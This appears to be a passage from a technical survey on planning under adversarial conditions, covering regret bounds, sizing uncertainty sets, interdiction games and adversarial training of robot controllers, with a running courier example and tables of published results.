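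Another way to limit the adversary is by the total amount the transitions deviate from a fixed model, called the corruption $C^P$. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Tiancheng Jin and colleagues (2023) achieve regret of order $\sqrt T+C^P$, even when the adversary chooses the costs freely. This bound still grows like $\sqrt T$ if the adversary changes the transitions in about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ episodes, but it grows in proportion to $T$ if the adversary changes them in a tenth of the episodes. When the costs are mostly random, a refined version of their method has regret of order $U+\sqrt{UC^L}+C^P$, where $C^L$ is the corruption of the costs and $U$ depends on how much worse the other actions are than the best ones.

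One bridge that the adversary controls every day is enough to make $C^P$ proportional to $T$. Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore let the adversary control the transitions completely, but only at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode. Let $z$ be a possible record of what happened at those steps. They write the visit frequencies in episode $t$ as

$$f_t(s,a)=\sum_z\mu(s,a,z)\,\varrho_t(z).$$

Here $\varrho_t(z)$ is the probability that the adversary's transitions lead to the outcomes in $z$ when the planner takes the actions in $z$. The factor $\mu(s,a,z)$ contains everything else, so it depends only on the planner's policy and the stable transitions. For example, if the adversary decides which bank of a river the courier reaches, the courier can plan a route from each bank, and the adversary affects only how often the courier uses each plan. Mirror descent updates $\mu$, whose set of possible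 values is the same in every episode, and treats $\varrho_t(z)$ as part of the cost.

If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{T(nm)^{\Lambda+1}}$, where $n$ now counts the states at each step. With 10 states, two actions, 20 steps and a single adversarial step, this is $400\sqrt T$. If every step is adversarial, Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a result from earlier in 2026 that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{(nm)^HT}$, or about $10^{13}\sqrt T$ in the example. Both figures measure regret against policies that remember earlier steps. This is a harder benchmark because such policies can beat all others when transitions are adversarial. The method requires knowing which steps are vulnerable. Without that knowledge, a more general version has regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$.

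Tian and colleagues compare their planner with an easier benchmark, the value of the game, which the planner could guarantee if it knew the rules. Their method has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against this benchmark, even though the planner never sees the opponent's actions and cannot learn the rules.

Two papers improved on this in 2026. In February, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a stricter benchmark, which equals the best policy in hindsight if the opponent never changes its policy. It achieved regret of order $\sqrt T$ against opponents who change only moderately. In November, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) removed that condition and achieved regret of order $H^{3/2}n\sqrt{mT}$ against any opponent. A planner facing unrestricted changes in transitions can therefore learn to do about as well as the one-shot worst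 case, but it can't always learn to exploit an opponent who plays badly.

### When low regret gives no protection

A fixed policy can be a poor benchmark. If the sensor stays on the north route for 500 days and then on the south route for 500, always going north costs 4 a day on average and always going south costs 5. Going south first and switching to north when the sensor moves would cost 2.5. A courier with zero regret against the best fixed route may thus incur 1.5 a day more than necessary. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead compares the planner with a sequence of policies that can change over time, for adversarial costs and known transitions.

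The problem is more serious if the adversary reacts to what the planner did before. Suppose there is no sensor, but whenever the courier goes north, the adversary adds a toll of 4 to both routes the next day. North is cheaper than south by 1 every day, with or without the toll, so a courier who always goes north has zero regret but pays 6 a day from the second day on. A courier who always goes south never triggers the toll and pays 3 a day, but has a regret of 1 a day by the usual definition. A courier using a low-regret method will therefore learn to go north and pay twice as much as necessary.

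The regret bound for fully observed costs holds here too, since its proof does not depend on how the adversary chooses $c_t$. The courier's average cost still cannot exceed the one-shot worst case by much. But regret evaluates the alternative policy on the costs the courier actually faced, not on those the adversary would have chosen in response to that policy.

Policy regret corrects this by letting the adversary react to the alternative policy as well. It can be impossible to keep low, because nothing the courier learns later can undo the first choice. Suppose the adversary secretly picks a route by tossing a coin, and permanently adds 4 to the cost of both routes if the courier takes that route on the first day. A courier who starts by going north triggers the increase half the time and then incurs a cost of at least 6 a day, while always going south would have cost 3. Averaged over the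 coin toss, the policy regret is 1.5 a day. It is no lower for a courier who goes south first and north on every later day.

Useful guarantees therefore need a limit on how the adversary reacts. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) cites a lower bound on policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even for problems without states, when the planner sees only the costs it incurs, compared with $\sqrt T$ for ordinary regret. If the adversary's reaction depends only on a short, known part of the past, the planner can add that part to the state, as it did with the adversary's remaining strikes. In the first toll example, it needs to add only the previous day's route. The toll is then an ordinary delayed cost, and solving the Bellman equation shows that the courier should always go south.

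## Testing how well a policy withstands the adversary

A policy's guarantee holds only against the adversary the planner assumed. The real adversary may be weaker, stronger or absent, so a planner should know the policy's cost in each case before relying on it.

### A procedure for judging a policy

If the model is small enough to solve, the check takes four steps.

1. Compute the policy's worst-case cost. For a rectangular uncertainty set, this means solving the adversary's own MDP.
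2. Compute a lower bound on the worst-case cost of every policy. To get one, fix any model the adversary could choose and solve the resulting ordinary MDP.
3. Compute the policy's nominal cost and subtract the lowest nominal cost that any policy achieves. The difference is the cost of robustness.
4. Repeat these calculations for weaker and stronger adversaries.

The lower bound is valid because every policy $\pi$ and every permitted model $P$ satisfy

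$$\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P')\ \ge\ C(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \min_{\pi'}C(\pi',P).$$

How tight the lower bound is depends on the choice of $P$. In the courier's problem with failing routes, the nominal model gives a bound of only 2.22. A model in which the north route fails half the time and the south route a fifth of the time gives 3.75. This equals the worst-case cost of always going south, so no policy has a lower worst-case cost.

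When the adversary's interventions are linked, a policy's worst-case cost is harder to compute, and a shortcut can rank policies wrongly. For the courier who passes five junctions, assuming a sensor at every junction gives upper bounds of 30 for always going north and 22.5 for tossing a coin each time, but the true worst-case costs are 14 and 14.5. A lower bound confirms that always going north is best. If the adversary watches each of the five north roads with probability 1/5, a north road costs 2.8 on average and a south road costs 3, so no policy can have a worst-case cost below 14.

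In the problem with failing routes, adversaries can differ in strength, which is the fraction of the assumed increase in failure probability that they can cause. At strength 0.5, the north route fails with probability 0.3 and the south route with probability 0.15.

| Strength | Worst case, always north | Worst case, always south | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 3.53 | 2.86 |
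| 1 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1.5 | 6.67 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

The best route changes at an adversary strength of 0.9. The south route is a poor choice against an adversary half as strong as assumed, but it limits the damage if the planner has underestimated the adversary.

If the uncertainty set contains the nominal model, the robust policy's nominal cost is at most its worst-case cost, which is at most the worst-case cost of the nominally best policy. The robust policy's extra nominal cost is therefore at most the amount by which the adversary could raise the cost of the nominally best policy. For the courier, the extra cost is 1.11 and the bound is $4-2.22=1.78$. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, show how this bound depends on the size of a Kullback–Leibler ball. The gap between a policy's nominal and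 worst-case values is at most proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, where $\rho$ is the maximum divergence allowed, so dividing $\rho$ by four halves the bound on the gap.

### Sizing an uncertainty set from data

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the planner can use statistics to choose the size of the set. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes two established constructions. One computes an exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, for the probability of each next state. The other puts an L1 ball around the observed frequencies. If the planner has observed an action $n$ times and it has $k$ possible next states, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$ when its radius is

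$$\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2^k-2}{\delta}}.$$

With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.27 for two next states and 0.58 for 20. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) describes this growth in the radius with the number of states as an important limitation of such sets. The binomial interval can be tighter. If a route failed in 10 of 100 attempts, the L1 ball allows failure probabilities up to 0.236, while the binomial interval allows them only up to 0.176.

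The amount of data can change the plan even when the estimates are equal. Suppose the south route failed in 100 of 1,000 attempts and the north route in 1 of 10. Both estimated failure rates are 0.1, but the 95% intervals extend to 0.12 for the south route and 0.445 for the north. The worst-case costs are 3.41 for the south and 3.60 for the north, so the courier goes south. If the north route had failed in 10 of 100 attempts, its worst-case cost would be 2.43 and the courier would go north. For an action with no data, the set contains every distribution, so a robust planner will usually avoid that action and never collect data on it.

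The chance that at least one set misses the truth can add up over the sets. Two 95% intervals, for example, are both correct with probability at least 90%. With 20 states and two actions in each, an error probability of at most $0.05/40=0.00125$ per state-action pair gives at least a 95% chance that all the sets contain the truth. The guarantee then covers every policy at once, so it still holds if the planner chooses a policy after seeing the data. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves a corresponding result for very general state spaces, including continuous ones.

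Coverage does not guarantee anything about the cost of a single run, and it applies only to the conditions under which the planner collected the data. A thousand trips without an opponent do not show how often an opponent could make a route fail, so the planner must base the size of the set on what it knows about the opponent's resources.

Full coverage is also more than the planner needs. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proves that a policy's computed worst-case cost is safe if, for every state $s$ and the action $a$ that the policy takes there,

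$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\hat v(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\hat v(s'),$$

where $\hat v$ gives the computed worst-case costs and $P$ is the true model. Take the earlier road to a traffic jam, a detour or the address, with remaining costs of 10, 4 and 0 and estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, an L1 ball of radius 0.2 does not contain them. But the highest expected cost in the ball is 5 and the true one is 3.8, so the plan is still safe. Using this to shrink the sets is difficult because $\hat v$ itself depends on them.

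Bayesian methods use prior knowledge to get smaller ambiguity sets. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) samples distributions from the posterior, which combines the prior with the data, and builds a ball around their mean that contains the required share of them. The coverage is only as reliable as the prior. The number of samples also matters. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) used 20 samples in its tests, so few that the radius of a 95% ball depends on the one or two most distant samples.

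A planner can also choose the set's size by comparing the consequences of different sizes. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) relates the size to how often the true outcome falls outside the set and how much worse the robust decision is than the best decision in hindsight. A larger set misses the true outcome less often but can make the decision overly conservative.

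### Finding the most damaging intervention

Suppose the adversary can make up to $B$ interventions from a list of $k$, and the planner finds out about them in time to make a new plan. Let $x_i=1$ if the adversary makes intervention $i$ and $x_i=0$ otherwise. The most damaging choice solves

$$\max_{x\in\{0,1\}^k,\ \sum_ix_i\le B}\ \min_\pi C(\pi,x).$$

This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (2021) calls the player who commits first the leader and the one who replies the follower. Here the adversary is the leader and the planner is the follower, so the solution is a lower bound on the worst-case cost of any policy the planner must fix in advance.

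If intervention on action $a$ in state $s$ adds $d(s,a)$ to its cost, the linear program over values turns the two levels into one:

$$\text{maximise } v(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le c(s,a)+d(s,a)\,x(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,$$

with $v(\text{goal})=0$ and the same limits on $x$. For the courier and a single sensor that adds 4, the best choice is the north route, which gives a cost of 3. If $x$ may take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program with the value 4.5, as in the game where the courier cannot see the sensor.

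When an intervention replaces the next-state distribution $P$ with $P'$, the planner's constraint must switch between the two. For a large enough constant $M$, the pair

$$v(s)\le c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')+M\,x(s,a),$$

$$v(s)\le c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P'(s'|s,a)v(s')+M\,(1-x(s,a))$$

does this, because $M$ makes one of the two constraints irrelevant.

The whole-number variables can still make these programs slow, and even the simplest bilevel problems are NP-hard. *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026) observes that most successful interdiction models have a follower whose problem is easy to solve or to rewrite as a tractable program. An MDP is such a problem if its states can be listed. For MDPs with too many states to list, *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) obtains an integer linear program when the value function is linear or has a linear approximation.

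The follower can be an imperfect planner. In *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader*, Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues (2010) model an evader who moves at random but prefers the least-cost path. The randomness can represent incomplete knowledge of the evader. Under this model the leader's problem is non-linear, so they use a heuristic to find good solutions quickly.

### How much damage a few changes did to standard planners

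*Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) measured the damage an adversary did to two widely used planners, neither of which had any defence against one. Finding the adversary's best intervention is NP-hard, so the study used an approximate search. A stronger search might have found more damage.

D\* Lite finds paths and replans when the map changes. In the tests, it guided an agent through random mazes while the adversary could add one or two walls. The adversary's success rate is the share of mazes in which the path became longer or the goal became unreachable. The figures for extra steps are averages.

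| What the adversary knew | Success, 1 wall | Success, 2 walls | Extra steps, 1 wall | Extra steps, 2 walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search heuristic and next move | 66.9% | 82.7% | 2.48 | 4.62 |
| Search heuristic | 57.5% | 79.7% | 2.27 | 4.44 |
| Neither | 60.4% | 82.8% | 2.53 | 5.48 |

Giving the adversary more knowledge of the planner made little difference. Another passage in the paper gives 56.5% and 79.0% for the adversary who knew neither, so differences of a few points between the rows are probably not meaningful.

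Vie and colleagues tested Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner, on seven types of problem, mostly from planning competitions. The adversary removed up to ten specific actions, such as loading one parcel onto one plane, before the planner started, and the planner had full information about which actions remained. The average extra costs exclude problems that became unsolvable.

| Problem type | Success, up to 4 removals | Extra cost, 1 removal | Extra cost, 4 removals | Extra cost, 10 removals |
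|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 85.7% | 0.21 | 8.57 | 14.5 |
| Floortile | 95.0% | 2.6 | 5.05 | 3.35 |
| Hiking | 75.0% | 2.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Tetris | 70.6% | 9.18 | 16.47 | 23.29 |
| Airport | 100% | 4.72 | All unsolvable | All unsolvable |
| Openstacks | 100% | All unsolvable | All unsolvable | All unsolvable |
| Data network | 41.7% | 56.75 | 73.83 | 120.16 |

In some types of problem, removing three of more than 500 actions made 70% of the problems unsolvable. The planner performed better when it could split the goal into independent parts, because an intervention then usually disrupted only one of them. The text reports a success rate of 58.3% for data networks, but the table reports 41.7%. The two add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate.

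With six removals, the average cost of the data-network plans fell by 7. Removing actions cannot lower the optimal cost, but Fast Downward was running in a mode that does not guarantee optimal plans, and the removals sometimes led it to a better one. The measured change in cost therefore combines the adversary's damage with changes in how far the planner's plans are from optimal. Separating the two requires the optimal cost, or bounds on it, before and after the intervention. The average can also fall because the worst-hit problems become unsolvable and drop out, so a test should always report unsolvable cases separately.

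### Training a policy against a learned adversary

For a robot with continuous movements, exact worst-case evaluation is usually infeasible. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained one neural network to control a simulated robot and another, the adversary, to push the robot off balance. RARL improves the controller for a while with the adversary fixed, then the adversary with the controller fixed, and repeats. A limit on the adversary's force serves as the uncertainty set. If the force is too large, the task becomes impossible and training fails.

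Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The table gives the best policies' rewards when tested with no disturbance.

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policies earned more reward than the baseline's on two tasks and slightly less on two others. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL earned more on every task except the pendulum, where the methods were similar. To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each fixed policy and separately changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground. RARL policies generally performed better in both tests.

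### Why a learned adversary gives only a lower bound

Any adversary $\hat\nu$ that stays within the limits satisfies

$$C(\pi,\hat\nu)\le\max_\nu C(\pi,\nu),$$

so a test against it shows that the worst-case cost is at least this high. It cannot show that the worst-case cost is no higher, because training may have missed a more damaging strategy.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen in a game where each player chooses one number. The planner chooses $\theta$ and the adversary chooses $\omega$, both between $-2$ and 2. With payoffs converted to costs, the planner's cost is $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$. The equilibrium is $\theta=\omega=0$, with a cost of 0. But both gradients are also zero wherever $\theta\omega=1/2$, and gradient training that starts with $\theta\omega>1/2$ stops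 there. For example, it can stop at $\theta=0.5$ and $\omega=1$, where the cost is $-0.25$. If the adversary switched to $\omega=-2$, the cost would be 2. Even a small change to $\omega$ would raise the cost slightly, but gradient training leaves $\omega$ where it is because the gradient is zero.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) likewise notes that equilibria can be prohibitively hard to find in deep reinforcement learning. Kim and Sreenath point out that testing a list of scenarios can also miss the worst case, because it may lie between the scenarios tested, as it did with the two diversions that shared a probability.

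A tester can raise the lower bound on worst-case damage by training several new adversaries from different starting points and keeping the most damaging one. Simulated costs are noisy, so picking the highest result tends to overstate the damage, and the tester should measure that adversary again in new simulations. On a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly, the tester can also check how far the learned adversary falls short of the worst case. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every permitted adversary, such as a feasible solution to the dual of the adversary's problem.

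### Penalising large disturbances

An adversary who seeks only to maximise cost tends to use as much force as it can, which can make training unstable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, therefore train the adversary to maximise the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_t\gamma^tc_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\big]},$$

where $w_t$ is the force at time $t$. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it pays only if the planner's cost more than quadruples. The controller still simply tries to lower its cost. Lee and Lee call the method CoDRA.

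The experiments compared the method with six others on two tasks, balancing a single pendulum and a double pendulum on a moving cart. All the methods build on DDPG, a standard learning method for continuous actions, and each had 20 training runs. The tests either applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 or changed the masses without applying a force. During training, the learned forces could not exceed 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double. The table gives average discounted costs for the single pendulum.

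| Training method | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Adversary has a 10% share in every action | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

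CoDRA was not the best method in any column. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the run and adds a penalty of 10, it did much better:

| Test on the double pendulum | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random force) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine combinations of masses | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force) |
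| Lower link half as heavy, upper link twice as heavy | 6.17 | 1.65 (adversary replaces actions) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8% of runs, compared with 54% to 100% for the other methods in the main comparison, which leaves out random-force training. At a force of 6, CoDRA's fell in 78% of runs and the others' in 87% to 100%. The difference in cost between CoDRA and RARL at that force is only marginally significant, and the difference in the average over masses is not significant.

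Even with no disturbance, CoDRA's cost was about a thirtieth of plain DDPG's, so some of its advantage may come from having learned to balance the double pendulum better in general. Lee and Lee also say that their force test "is not a worst-case evaluation", since the force is constant and does not respond to the controller. The results show that the policies cope with some unfamiliar conditions, but not how they would perform against a new adversary trained to defeat them.

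### Training for changed dynamics

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, calculates the adversary's best choice within a Kullback–Leibler ball instead of using an opponent that searches for damaging forces. This choice weights the next states exponentially towards bad outcomes, and RAPO trains a network to predict how steep the weighting should be for each state and action. It also runs a set of simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. The weighting can only favour outcomes that the simulators produce, so RAPO can still miss dynamics outside their range.

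In the main test, a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d, walked while the experimenters scaled its mass, inertia, friction or motor torque, one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Values from 0.8 to 1.2 counted as familiar. With five training runs per setting, RAPO earned about as much reward as PPO, a standard learning method, in the familiar range. Outside that range, RAPO earned more than PPO and the three robust methods in the comparison. The paper shows these results only as curves. Raising friction above its normal value had no effect on any method, so that half of the friction test does not measure robustness. Performance in unfamiliar conditions fell when Kim and Sreenath removed either the network or the weighting of simulators, and fell most when they removed both. Tests on three other simulated robots gave similar results.

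In a harder task, a quadrotor had to guide a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The familiar conditions had loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The unfamiliar ones had a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random disturbances up to twice as large. The table gives the load's typical distance from the path (root-mean-square error), excluding crashes.

| Training method | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Crashes |
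|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with random parameters | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst simulated cases) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The paper bases the crash rates on 20 episodes. With the same kind of 95% interval that the courier used for route failures, no crashes in 20 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 17%. Rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with 20 episodes, so some methods may have been tested on more.

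RAPO needs more computation per training step than PPO because it evaluates several simulators. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised the normalised reward from 0.65 to 0.73 on Walker2d and from 0.50 to 0.62 on a four-legged robot. Going from 16 to 32 changed little. In the Walker2d tests, the physical parameters stayed fixed throughout each episode. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that fixed parameters make a weaker adversary than a rectangular one, which can choose again at every step.

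### Are robust policies too cautious?

A common objection to robust policies is that they sacrifice too much performance to guard against rare events, and some of the results support it. On the single pendulum, training against an adversary that interfered with the actions raised the undisturbed cost from 0.61 to 4.24 or 8.17. EPOpt's quadrotor was less accurate than PPO's in familiar conditions. The courier's robust choice, going south, is also hard to defend if attacks are rare. If the adversary is present at its assumed strength on a share $q$ of days, always going north costs an average of $2.22+1.78q$ a day and always going south costs $3.33+0.42q$, so south has the lower average cost only if the adversary is present on more than 82% of days.

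Other results suggest that making a policy robust can sacrifice little performance under normal conditions. RAPO's accuracy in familiar conditions was within 0.1 cm of PPO's, and CoDRA had the lowest undisturbed cost on the double pendulum. But no policy can beat the nominal optimum in the nominal model, so if adversarial training lowers the undisturbed cost, ordinary training had not found the best policy. These experiments show that robust training need not do worse than ordinary training in practice, but they don't measure how much performance robustness sacrifices relative to the true optimum.

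Much of the caution comes from uncertainty sets that are larger than the data require. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) constructs substantially tighter sets than standard interval methods do, and still guarantees that they contain the true model with high probability. The exact sets are not rectangular and are hard to plan with, so the paper also offers a range of larger sets that are easier to compute with.

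Knowing how probabilities are linked can make the courier less cautious too. With only ten attempts on the north route, the courier had to allow for a failure probability of 0.445 there and went south. If the courier knows that both routes fail for the same reason and equally often, it can pool all 1,010 attempts. The upper end of the 95% interval for the failure probability is then only 0.12, the worst-case cost of going north falls from 3.60 to 2.27, and the courier goes north.

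The case for caution depends heavily on how strong a real adversary is, which better statistics cannot determine. If the adversary is one and a half times as strong as the courier assumed, always going south has a lower average cost once the adversary is present on 29% of days.
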